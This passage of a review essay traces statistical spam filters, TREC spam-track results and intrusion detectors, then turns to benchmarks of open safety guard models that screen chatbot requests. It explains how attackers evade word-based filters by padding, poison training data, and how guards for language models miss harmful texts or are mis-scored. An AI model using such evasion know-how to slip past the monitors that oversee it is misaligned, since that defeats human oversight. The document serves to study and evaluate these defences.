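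| Evidence used | Junk caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Words and phrases | 94.3% | 5.3% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 98.3% | 0% |

The percentages imply that only 76 of the test messages were legitimate. With so few, a filter that wrongly flags nearly 4% of legitimate mail would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. The team also trained the filter on a year of one user's mail and ran it on the following week's 222 messages. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories of little importance to the user.

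In another experiment, the filter had to separate pornographic junk from other junk. This would have given users a more specific reason for each block, but recall fell from 94% to 77%, partly because each category had fewer training examples.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that a filter trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. The filter gives every word a spam probability and combines the 15 probabilities furthest from 50%.

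One borderline spam message in the essay shows how much a person can learn from these scores. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 99%, while "shortest" and "mandatory" each had 4.7%. All 15 words together gave 90.3%, just above the 90% threshold. Graham could tell that "republic" scored high because of Nigerian scam emails, and that the 91% for "enter" was a mistake, because the word usually came from unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently here. Without "enter", the total would have been about 49%, so the filter caught this message only because of that mistake.

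Graham proposed giving users a second delete button, "delete as spam", so that every correction would update the word counts to reflect that person's own mail. In his case, the name of the programming language Lisp was almost enough to get a message through the filter. Mozilla soon built junk-mail classification into its mail program.

*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), a follow-up essay, gives figures from continued use. In one month, the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. It had wrongly flagged 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, not counting a few that were hard to classify even by hand. Graham treated these five errors as bugs. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. He had recently given capitalised words their own entries in the table, and many of those entries came from Nigerian scams. Each capitalised word therefore added to the spam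 score, although the capitals were a single piece of evidence. Graham could trace the error to that change by looking at the word scores.

### The TREC spam tracks

Graham's results were hard to reconcile with those of Pantel and Lin, whose 1998 filter caught 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. Pantel and Lin had used different mail and much less of it. From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, tested filters under the same conditions.

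*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes how the organisers tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages from four collections. A filter received messages one at a time, in the order they had arrived, and returned a verdict and a score for each. It then received the correct answer before the next message. The public collection combined mail from the energy company Enron with recent spam, altered to look as if Enron's employees had received it. The other three were the private mail of individuals known as Mr. X, S. B. and T. M.

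Labeling the messages correctly took several rounds of checking. Mr. X's records listed 421 spam messages as legitimate. Without corrections, the best filters would have appeared to make more than ten times as many false positives as they did.

The table gives the share of spam that five filters missed when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of legitimate mail. The last four filters are Bayesian and use word counts.

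| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| SpamAssassin (Bayesian part only) | 2.6% | 6.2% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| SpamProbe | 2.8% | 15.5% | 28.8% | 12.0% |
| Bogofilter | 3.4% | 3.9% | 31.0% | 19.9% |
| SpamBayes | 6.9% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% |

In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) calls the compression models' performance the most startling result. They did very well on the public mail, but Bogofilter missed less than half as much of Mr. X's spam as they did. Comparisons at such a strict threshold are easily upset. S. B., for example, had only 6,231 legitimate messages, and 0.1% of that is about six, so a few odd newsletters could change the ranking.

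Some filters' scores were of little use for setting a strict threshold. At its own setting, DSPAM, another Bayesian filter, missed 1.0% of the public spam and flagged 1.0% of legitimate mail. With false positives limited to 0.1%, it missed 89% of the spam, because a few legitimate messages scored as high as most of the spam.

### Compression models as sequence models

A compression program saves space by predicting the next character and using fewer bits to store more probable characters. Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006), in *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, trained one model on spam and another on legitimate mail, then assigned each new message to the class whose model would compress it better.

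This is another way to compute a likelihood ratio. A character with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so if the spam model needs 10 bits fewer than the other model, the message is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable under the spam model. The probability of the whole message is a product:

P(message) = the product, over every position i, of P(character i given the k characters before it)

The formula resembles that of an HMM, but the state is the last k characters, so an auditor can see it and doesn't have to guess what it stands for. In one of the two algorithms that Bratko and colleagues tested, k is 6, and the model is a table of how often each character followed each string of up to six characters. Suppose "priz" occurred ten times in the spam and was followed by "e" nine times and by "i" once. The model subtracts half an occurrence from each count, which gives "e" a probability of 0.85 and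 "i" 0.05. It divides the remaining 0.10 among all other characters according to what followed the shorter string "riz".

Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) explains why character models help against disguised words. A word-based filter treats a misspelled drug name as a new word, so nothing it has learned about the original applies. A character model predicts the altered letter badly but soon recognises the unaltered letters after it.

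The version Bratko and colleagues recommend also keeps adapting to the message while classifying it. Their example is a researcher who gets a lot of spam about prescription drugs and then receives a legitimate email about drug discovery. The first "drugs" is strong evidence of spam. By the fifth, the model of legitimate mail has adapted to the word and assigns it a much higher probability, so the repetition adds little evidence. This adaptation reduces one kind of double-counting that makes naive Bayes overconfident about long messages, and it substantially improved the results.

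An auditor can still divide the score exactly among the characters, but an entry for what follows "priz" is a less satisfying reason than an entry for "prize". These models also have far more entries than a word table. Few working filters adopted them, probably mainly because of the memory they required.

### Later tests and the value of feedback

Few users correct their filter after every message, so some filters in the 2006 tests received the correct answers only after a delay, usually of 500 to 1,000 messages. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) reports how often a random legitimate message got a higher spam score than a random spam message. For the best filter on all the mail combined, this happened 0.03% of the time with immediate feedback and 0.19% with delayed feedback.

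The best and median filters both did better than those of the previous year, and the new mail was no harder to classify than the old. Cormack concludes that "spammers have not defeated filters", though he had not yet compared the two years in detail.

In 2007 Cormack entered filters of his own, described in *University of Waterloo Participation in the TREC 2007 Spam Track* (Cormack, 2007). One used logistic regression on strings of four characters, another was a compression model, and a third combined the two. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes the kinds of feedback the filters received. In one test, they were told whether each of the first 10,000 messages was spam and got no feedback afterwards. In another, they got feedback for only some of the recipients. The table uses the same measure of ranking error as before, taken from NIST's results sheets for the two tests,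 both named *wat*.

| Filter | Feedback stops after 10,000 messages | Feedback from some recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0105% | 0.0514% |
| Compression model | 0.0207% | 0.1087% |
| Both combined | 0.0086% | 0.0516% |

Logistic regression made about half as many ranking errors as the compression model. This fits the finding that discriminative models tend to overtake generative ones when data are plentiful, although the two filters also used different features. Combining the two filters made no clear difference.

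The source of the feedback mattered more. At its default threshold, the logistic regression filter missed 59 of 50,199 spam messages in the first test and 882 in the second. It flagged a similar share of legitimate mail in both. It had trouble with mail sent to people who never reported anything.

The filter took about 100 lines of code and output log-odds directly. Cormack thought it was perhaps slightly less accurate than the best support vector machine (SVM), a discriminative method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. But he considered its scores easier to interpret and calibrate, since an SVM's score is a distance that does not translate directly into a probability. CRM114's developers found that their filter became two to three times as accurate when they replaced its Markov model with an SVM. By 2007, then, plain naive Bayes was no longer the best statistical filter,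 but some of the methods that beat it were still fairly readable.

### When senders adapted

Retraining dealt with some early tricks. Graham noticed that a misspelling meant to hide a word soon became stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because hardly anyone but spammers used it. He had more trouble with spam written in ordinary language. Of the four spam messages that got through in his one-month test, two happened to contain words common in his own mail, and another was neutral text followed by a link.

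*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a sender and a filter. The sender gains something from each spam message that gets through and loses something with each change to it. The filter loses something with each error. The sender gets a message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter by making the changes that lose the least, provided that the gain outweighs the loss. The paper's filter is designed for such a sender, so it also takes into account which spam messages the sender might have turned into the one received.

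Suppose a message has a probability of 0.0001 among legitimate mail and 0.00001 among undisguised spam. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, and with even prior odds an ordinary filter lets it through. But if senders would turn other spam messages, with a total probability of 0.0004, into this one, the ratio becomes 0.00041/0.0001 = 4.1 and a filter that accounts for these changes blocks it. In experiments with spam, such a filter did far better than standard naive Bayes. The method depends on good estimates of the changes senders can make and the drawbacks of each for them, and it can block a legitimate message just because it resembles disguised spam.

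Lowd and Meek measured a simpler form of evasion in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. An attacker with no access to either filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 or fewer ordinary words. When the attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough. Frequent retraining was an effective defence.

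Other attackers aim at the training data. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes block so much legitimate mail that people would stop using it. A more focused attack made the filter block particular messages that the victim was expecting. One of their defences measures how each new training message affects accuracy on mail with known labels, and rejects messages that reduce it. Another adjusts the filter's thresholds as the scores shift.

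Readable word weights explain only part of this. Publishing the table of weights spares attackers trial and error, but Lowd and Meek's attackers didn't need the table. An operator can also show it to an auditor without publishing it. Graham expected filters trained on each user's own mail to be harder to beat because every table would be different.

These attacks work because the filters add up evidence from individual words. In naive Bayes and logistic regression, a word typical of legitimate mail lowers the spam score by the same amount regardless of the other words in the message, so enough of these words can outweigh any evidence of spam. A linear filter with a million features that no person could interpret would have the same weakness. Graham's limit of 15 words reduces the effect of padding, and for a simple word table, an auditor can prove how much a given number of added words could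 change the score.

Any filter that learns from mail can be poisoned, and any filter that returns verdicts lets attackers experiment, including filters built on character models. *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (Burago, 2014) studies how an adversary could reverse the verdicts of such models with a few changes to the text. Poisoning is easier to detect and undo in a readable model. If ordinary words suddenly acquire high spam scores, an administrator can find the messages responsible and subtract their counts.

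### Neural filters at large mail providers

Google announced in 2019 that new models built with TensorFlow, its software library for neural networks, were blocking about 100 million additional spam messages a day in Gmail. In 2023 it described RETVec, a small neural component that addresses altered spellings, a problem compression models had addressed with counts. RETVec turns the characters of each word into a vector. It is trained to give a word and its misspellings similar vectors, so altered spellings are less likely to mislead the classifier that reads the vectors.

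Google reported that replacing the previous component in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec improved the detection rate by 38%, lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of specialised computer chips by 83%. These are all relative changes. A detection rate that starts above about 72% can't rise by 38% of its value without passing 100%, yet Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam. The 38% must refer to a subset of mail or to some other measure, such as the reduction in missed spam, so it can't be compared with the TREC results.

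Labonne and Moran's *Spam-T5* (2023) compares several language models more directly with naive Bayes and other older methods, using four public datasets. The language models did better in most cases. Their advantage was largest when there were few labelled examples, a situation in which naive Bayes used to do better than other classifiers. Language models learn a great deal about English before they are trained to detect spam, so they need fewer examples.

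### What else decided whether a message got through

Mail providers have always used other evidence alongside the text classifier. They track how much spam comes from each internet address and domain, using both automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "report spam". They can mark mail from a source with a very bad reputation as spam, whatever its text. Authentication lets the receiving server check that a message really comes from the domain it names, which stops a spammer from using another domain's reputation. Since 2024 Gmail has required authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its users.

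Evidence about the sender can be enough to identify spam. Graham wrote in 2003 that a filter could use the headers alone to catch spam from companies claiming to run opt-in mailing lists. But he expected that some messages from senders willing to falsify their headers would get past network-level filters.

Many filters also kept hand-written rules. SpamAssassin combined these with a Bayesian classifier, and TREC 2005 tested it both as shipped and with the Bayesian classifier alone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the shipped version missed 31% of spam in the public mail, while the Bayesian classifier missed 2.6%. On Mr. X's mail, the shipped version did slightly better, missing 5.0% against 6.2%. A version that used Mr. X's own configuration missed 2.5%, the best result of any filter on his mail at that false-positive rate.

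TREC gives the best evidence about the classifiers themselves, because the filters could not consult blocklists or other online services during the tests. Most filters could still use the headers, and in the main tests they received a correct label after every message. A chatbot guard has less information. It may have some data about the account that sent a request, but users who ask for harmful help have no reason to report that the guard let their requests through.

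## What intrusion detection showed

Designers of intrusion detection systems usually have plenty of records of normal activity but few of attacks, whereas a spam filter can learn from thousands of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. The next attack may also be of a kind that nobody has recorded. Designers can write signatures that match known attacks, or they can use anomaly detection, which models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it.

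### Four models of the same programs

Warrender and colleagues compared four methods, including the 40-state HMMs described earlier, on the same traces from eight Unix programs, among them a mail server, a printing program and the login program. A trace lists every system call that one process makes, in order. Most of the traces came from real use. The attacks included copies of programs altered to contain a hidden way in, and attempts to use up a machine's memory or network connections.

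The simplest method lists every sequence of six consecutive calls in the training traces. When the program runs again, the monitor checks each sequence of six consecutive calls in the new trace and counts a mismatch if it is not on the list. It raises an alarm when enough of the last 20 sequences are mismatches.

Suppose the windows were only three calls long and the one training trace was open, read, write, read, write, close. The list would contain open-read-write, read-write-read, write-read-write and read-write-close. If the program later made the calls open, read, read, write, close, two of its three windows would be new: open-read-read and read-read-write. An auditor can confirm this by searching the training trace for those two windows.

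A variant of the list also counts a window as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data. Another method learns rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones and counts a mismatch when the program breaks a rule that nearly always held in training. The HMM flags improbable calls.

| Method | What the monitor stores | Intrusions caught | Training time, largest data set |
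|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Every window seen in training | 96.9% | A few hours |
| List with frequencies | The same windows and their counts | 96.9% | A few hours |
| Learned rules | Rules that predict the next call | 95.3% | A few hours |
| HMM | Transition and emission probabilities | 96.9% | About two months |

The percentages are averages over the data sets, at thresholds the researchers picked to catch more than 95% of intrusions. The HMM and the two lists each missed two traces of the altered login program, and the rules missed three. Some of the login traces record ordinary users logging in while the hidden code stayed inactive, which is a hard test for any behaviour monitor.

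The test was also lenient in counting one alarm anywhere in an intrusion as a detection. The printing attack, for example, consisted of 1,001 print jobs, and an alarm on any of them was enough. False alarms were counted for each decision, and even a tiny rate can be too high. A typical trace has about a thousand calls, so one false alarm per thousand decisions would flag roughly every trace. On the mail server's test data, which contain 35.6 million calls, that rate would produce about 35,600 false alarms.

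At the chosen thresholds, each method's false-positive rate varied by orders of magnitude between programs. The frequency variant was consistently the worst, because a few windows dominate some traces and make other normal windows look suspiciously rare. None of the other three was best on every program. The same printing program caused more false alarms at the University of New Mexico, where the records covered fifteen months, than at MIT, where they covered two weeks. Warrender and colleagues suspected that users' habits and the network had changed more over the longer period.

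The HMM had the best average accuracy, but the counting method favoured it. One misplaced call can cause mismatches in several overlapping windows, as in the example above, while the HMM checks each call once. The HMM also generalises better in some cases. If a program made the same call one, three or four times in a row during training, an HMM will probably accept two in a row, while the list will flag them. In these data, such flags were always false alarms. But an HMM may also accept the start of one normal pattern joined to the end of another, and so miss a real anomaly.

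Warrender and colleagues concluded that "weaker methods than HMMs are likely sufficient" for this problem. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they warned that one more data set might have changed the ranking. Their results still show that two months of training brought little benefit. The list is also much easier to audit, because every entry is something the program did, whereas an HMM's states have no names. In one data set, about 1.5 million windows contained at most roughly a thousand different ones, which an auditor could read in under three hours.

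The choice of signal made this possible. A program with special privileges does a narrow job with about 40 different system calls, so its normal behaviour soon repeats itself. Warrender and colleagues judged that the choice of what to observe mattered more than the choice of model, which researchers had overemphasized. Ordinary language lacks this regularity, since almost any long message contains a run of six words that no training set includes. A plain list of previously seen sequences would be useless for judging chatbot requests, though it might work for an agent that performs the same few tasks every day. Attackers can also imitate normal sequences, so when an HMM monitor raises no alarm about a Unix program or an AI agent, the operator knows only that the behaviour looked ordinary.

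### Conditional random fields on the KDD data

Gupta, Nath and Kotagiri (2010), in *Layered Approach Using Conditional Random Fields for Intrusion Detection*, reported that CRFs detected attacks much better than decision trees and naive Bayes did. They used KDD '99, a public set of connection records from a data-mining contest. Each record describes one network connection by 41 features, such as its duration, its protocol and the number of failed logins. The attacks fall into four categories:

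- Probes scan a network for weaknesses.
- Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks try to make a machine or service unavailable.
- Remote-to-local (R2L) attacks give an outsider access to a machine.
- User-to-root (U2R) attacks give an ordinary user an administrator's powers.

The filter has a separate CRF layer for each attack category. Ganapathy, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2015), in *An Intelligent CRF Based Feature Selection for Effective Intrusion Detection*, report that the probe layer uses only 5 features, the DoS layer 9, the R2L layer 14 and the U2R layer 8. If a layer labels a record as an attack, the filter blocks the record, and the operator knows from the layer which kind of attack to suspect. Otherwise the record goes on to the next layer.

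This arrangement makes an alarm easier to trace. However, Ibrahim, Badr and Shaheen (2012) point out in *Adaptive Layered Approach using Machine Learning Techniques with Gain Ratio* that it may also increase false alarms, because a normal record has to pass all four layers. If each layer wrongly flagged 1% of normal records and the layers made their mistakes independently, the complete filter would flag 3.9% of them.

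The table compares the share of each category that five methods detected. Ganapathy and colleagues list the figures for the CRF, the decision tree and the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. UC San Diego's *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* gives the contest winner's figures. The last row gives the figures for Yeung and Chow's density model, as reported in *Application of Data Mining to Network Intrusion Detection* (2010).

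| Method | Probe | DoS | R2L | U2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered CRF | 98.6% | 97.4% | 29.6% | 86.3% |
| Contest winner | 83.3% | 97.1% | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 80.8% | 97.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 88.7% | 97.2% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| Density model | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.2% | 93.6% |

In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues report an improvement of 34.8% for U2R attacks and 34.5% for R2L attacks. The R2L figure must be relative, since a gain of 34.5 percentage points would exceed the CRF's total detection rate for those attacks. Even with this improvement, the CRF missed about 70% of R2L attacks.

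The density model was trained only on normal records. It places a small bell curve on each one, adds the curves up, and flags a new record if the total at that point is low. This fairly simple method did slightly better than the CRF in three of the four categories. The comparison is loose, because the researchers may have split the data differently and only the contest winner's row includes a false-positive rate (0.5%). Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the CRF's high U2R figure to the CRF itself.

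The CRF's strength is using the labels of neighbouring items, but it's not obvious that this helps on these data. The UCI KDD Archive, which distributes them, notes that R2L and U2R attacks don't seem to form frequent patterns from one connection to the next. In Ganapathy and colleagues' examples, one observation is a protocol and another is a service, so the chain appears to run across the properties of a single connection. The gain on rare attacks may therefore have come from considering related properties together, or simply from training a separate model on well-chosen features for each category.

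### What the faults in the data do to the claim

The KDD records come from a test bed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to Haines, Kendall and colleagues, it generated traffic resembling that of a government site and launched more than 300 instances of 38 automated attacks. A detector can do well on such data by learning quirks of the simulation. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies*, Mahoney reports a system that caught 75% of new attacks with 10 false alarms a day on a related data set from the same laboratory. He regarded the figure as misleading because the background traffic was simulated and his algorithms were sensitive to its artefacts.

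The proportion of attacks in the KDD data is also unlike that of a real network. According to *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008), the usual training set has 396,743 attack records and 97,278 normal ones, so about 80% are attacks. The test set is similar, and a filter that labelled every record an attack would be 80.5% accurate on it. In Axelsson's hypothetical installation, by contrast, 20 records in a million belonged to an attack. Precision measured on the KDD data is therefore almost useless for predicting what share of alarms would be genuine in use.

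Most of the attack records are DoS, and many are duplicates. *A Performance Comparison of Data Mining Algorithms Based Intrusion Detection System* (2020) notes both the duplication and the skewed categories as faults. A model can do well on DoS by learning to recognise a few heavily repeated attacks. This probably explains why all five methods in the table are within a point of each other on DoS, although they differ widely elsewhere.

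The rare categories have the opposite problem. The training set has 52 U2R records and the test set has 228, so each test record changes the detection rate by 0.44 percentage points. On that test set, the gap between the CRF and the density model would amount to about 17 records. Ganapathy and colleagues list the CRF's U2R detection rate as 86.3% in one comparison and 62.4% in another. The set-ups presumably differed, but a change of that size shows that neither figure is very reliable. In the second comparison, only 55% of the CRF's U2R flags were correct.

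The test set is more demanding because it includes attack types that are missing from the training set. These account for 189 of the 228 U2R records and 63% of the R2L records. Some of the low scores in the table may therefore reflect new attacks rather than a poor model of old ones. An average over both kinds of attack doesn't show which problem a filter has.

NSL-KDD, a revised version of the KDD Cup 99 dataset, removes the duplicate records. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to separate attacks from normal records and reported that a decision tree detected every attack with no false alarms. They concede that the revised data may still not represent real networks. The perfect score is more likely to be the result of an overly easy test or leaked information than a sign that the tree would make no mistakes on live traffic.

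The KDD results show only that a layered CRF did better than several standard classifiers on one artificial benchmark. They cannot show how many attacks it would catch on a real network, or that CRFs are the best readable model for intrusion detection.

The team also tested CRFs on its own data in *User Session Modeling for Effective Application Intrusion Detection* (Gupta, Nath and Ramamohanarao, 2008). Students used an online shop for five days and produced 117 normal sessions. The researchers then produced 45 attack sessions by hand. Each event was a request to the shop, with six features such as the amount of data sent and the number of database queries the request caused. Here the CRF labelled a real sequence of events, and the researchers varied how many events it considered together.

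The CRF and a support vector machine performed about equally well on undisguised attacks. The researchers then mixed normal events into the attack sessions until only 60% of the events were part of the attack. The CRF's best F1 was 0.87, when it considered 15 events together, and the support vector machine's was 0.82, when it considered 17. Naive Bayes and the decision tree did poorly. The CRF's score rose as it took in more events, as one would expect if context were helping. But with 45 attack sessions, its lead of 0.05 is uncertain, and an attack that makes up 60% of a session is not very well hidden.

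### Hidden Markov models and neural networks on the same data

Ourston, Matzner and colleagues studied attacks that take place in stages over a long period, with several interchangeable actions at each stage. An HMM suits these attacks because a hidden state can represent a stage, and its emissions can represent the possible actions at that stage. In a 2003 conference paper, they reported that HMMs generally detected such attacks better than decision trees and much better than neural networks.

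Neural networks that read sequences have since become much stronger. Wang and Stadler (2024), in *IT Intrusion Detection Using Statistical Learning and Testbed Measurements*, compared HMMs with a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a random forest. An LSTM is a neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next, and a random forest combines many decision trees. They ran 1,000 attacks of each of two types on an emulated company network and recorded 50 measurements every 30 seconds. After discarding constant and redundant measurements, they kept either the best one or the best four.

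Each model had to identify when the attack began, which type it was, and what the attacker did at each of ten steps. To identify the type, the researchers trained one HMM for each of the two attack types, ran the forward recursion on both HMMs and chose the more probable type. The table gives the accuracy for the first attack type with four measurements, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Start of attack | Type of attack | Each action | All ten actions |
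|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM trained with known actions | 99.4% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 38.8% |
| HMM trained without them | 99.3% | 100% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| LSTM | 97.8% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Random forest | 99.3% | 76.3% | 45.9% | 0% |

The HMM was slightly better at identifying the start and type of the attack, and the LSTM was far better at reconstructing the whole sequence. Part of the LSTM's lead comes from compounding errors. If a model gets 92.4% of single actions right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 45% of the time.

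The HMM's main assumption accounts for more of it. In the first attack type, the attacker scans the network several times, and different scans come before different exploits. An HMM whose states are the actions predicts the next action from the last one alone, so after a scan it cannot use the attacker's earlier steps to predict which exploit comes next. The LSTM can use them. However, each attack type followed one fixed script of 17 steps, which a network that retains earlier steps could simply learn. Real attackers vary their order, and Wang and Stadler leave that case to future work.

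Every test sequence also contained the start of an attack. The experiment therefore measures how well a model analyses an attack that is known to have happened. It gives no false-positive rate for days without an attack, which is the more important number for a filter. Wang and Stadler call the HMM an attractive choice because it needs less computation and training data, can learn without labelled actions and can handle sequences of any length. They also write that it matches the LSTM's accuracy, which is true for the start and type of an attack but clearly not for the sequence of actions.

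The choice of signal again accounted for much of the models' success. The best single measurement was a count of alerts from Snort, an intrusion detection system that experts had already built with hand-written rules to filter for attacks. With that count alone, every statistical model found the start of the attack more than 95% of the time.

Comparisons on single connection records turn out differently. When Ibrahim and colleagues separated attacks from normal traffic in NSL-KDD, naive Bayes caught 98.6% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 16.8%, and a multilayer perceptron caught 93.4% with a rate of 9.5%, so neither was clearly better. In *A Performance Comparison of Data Mining Algorithms Based Intrusion Detection System*, which uses the same data, naive Bayes wrongly flagged 9.3% of normal connections in one test, against 0.5% for a random forest. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute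 naive Bayes's errors to its assumption that features are independent, because the features of a connection are often correlated. Counting correlated evidence twice seems to have done more harm here than in email. A single decision tree, which anyone can read as a set of if-then rules, did far better than naive Bayes in both studies, so readability was not the cause.

### Why learned detectors struggled in use

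In 1999 Warrender and colleagues wrote that few of the many sophisticated methods for detecting intrusions were widely used. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in spam filtering and product recommendation but rarely appeared in working intrusion detection systems, most of which still relied on signatures.

Their central argument is that machine learning is good at recognising things like those in its training data, while anomaly detection requires finding things unlike them. A spam filter is trained on examples of both classes, but an anomaly detector is trained on only one. Relying on it means assuming that the training data cover normal activity so well that anything else is suspicious. This is rarely true on a large network, where traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and new software or a misconfigured machine can produce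 harmless patterns that nobody has seen before.

Mistakes also do more harm than in most other uses of machine learning. A wrong book recommendation does little harm, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce enough false alarms to fill an analyst's day, as the base-rate calculation showed. Public data sets as poor as KDD '99 made it hard to discover these problems before a system went into use.

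Sommer and Paxson call another difficulty the semantic gap. Suppose a detector reports that a workstation sent out far more data than usual at three in the morning, with an anomaly score of 0.97. The operator has to decide whether to disconnect the machine. The cause could be a backup, a large upload by someone working late, or a thief copying files, and the score does not distinguish between them. Even knowing all the facts may not be enough to decide, because the decision also depends on local rules, and a university may allow file-sharing that a bank forbids.

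A readable model closes only part of this gap. The plain list of system calls can show an operator exactly which six calls were new, but not whether they did any harm. The layered CRF can identify the category of attack, and an HMM with named states can show that a scan came before a login. This information is more useful, but the developers could name the categories and states only because they had labelled examples of the attacks. A detector trained only on normal activity cannot name the attacks it flags, so the more a detector relies on novelty, the less its output explains what it has found.

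Sommer and Paxson's objections are strongest against a system that looks for any kind of anomaly in all of a network's traffic. They are weaker against a monitor for one program, where normal behaviour is narrow and an unfamiliar sequence is stronger evidence of an attack. The objections do not prove that learned detectors must fail, and Sommer and Paxson did not claim that they do. Rimmer (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, still treats detecting unfamiliar attacks as an open research area.

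Stanford University lecture slides that draw on Sommer and Paxson recommend narrowing the system's scope, favoring classification over the search for outliers, and giving analysts background information so that they can check each alert faster. The slides also suggest using machine learning to identify which features matter, then building an ordinary detector from those features. The operator would then run a rule that a person can read, and the learned model would be used only during development.

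## How guards for language models perform on current benchmarks

Developers of chatbot guards have many labelled examples of harm, which designers of anomaly detectors lacked. Researchers have turned such examples into public benchmarks and have scored many guards on the same texts. The scores depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose and how they interpreted each guard's output.

### Fourteen open guards on one test

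Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards with public weights on 79,331 English texts, 54.7% of them labelled unsafe. The harms include violence, hate speech, self-harm, profanity and health misinformation. Recall ranged from 84.0% for Alibaba's Qwen Guard to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a small model built only to detect hate speech. The table shows seven of the guards. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision.

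| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
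| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But a filter that flagged every text would rank first, and would also have a higher F1 (0.71) than eight of the 14 guards. Qwen Guard, which leads the ranking, has a false-positive rate of 46%, which no chatbot service could accept if its ordinary traffic resembled these texts.

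The correlation between size and recall across the 14 guards is slightly positive and far from significant (r = 0.21, p = 0.48), though the paper calls it inverse. The guards also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show whether enlarging a particular guard would help.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares two sizes of Llama Guard 3. The version with 1 billion parameters had an accuracy of 59.9%, and the version with 8 billion had 48.4%. The smaller version caught more of the harmful prompts (58%, compared with 22%) but passed fewer of the harmless ones (64%, compared with 97%). Most of the test prompts were harmful, so accuracy on this test favours a guard that flags more.

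Some of the low recall probably reflects disagreement about what a guard should block. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones, which may be because its list of hazards doesn't include swearing. Harsh and colleagues suspect that it matches keywords and misses implicit harm, but this is less likely because swearing is the kind of harm that keywords catch most easily. EthicalEye, a much smaller model, caught 92% of the profane texts but only 19% of the violent ones.

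### How one label moved a guard from first to tenth

Qwen Guard can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have changed the results as follows:

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 0.756 | 46% |
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 0.613 | 7% |

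The second reading would put Qwen Guard tenth instead of first. The two readings act as two thresholds on the same guard, which allows a fairer comparison than the ranking. At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen Guard catches 47% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%. Qwen Guard is therefore better on this test, but its lead is much smaller than in the published recall figures.

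Qwen Guard's developers report its results in what *Exstill* (2026) calls "best mode", which uses whichever of the two readings of its third label scores better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose one reading before knowing the right answers, so best mode inflates the scores of any guard with a third label.

The correct labels also depend on a cut-off. Most of the texts come with a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues treated anything above 0.5 as unsafe. Changing the cut-off would change Qwen Guard's measured precision even though its output stayed the same. At 0.3, 90.6% of the samples would be labelled unsafe and precision would be 96.5%. At 0.7, the figures would be 24.5% and 33.8%. The top three guards by recall ranked in the same order at every cut-off tested.

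### All the safe texts came from one source

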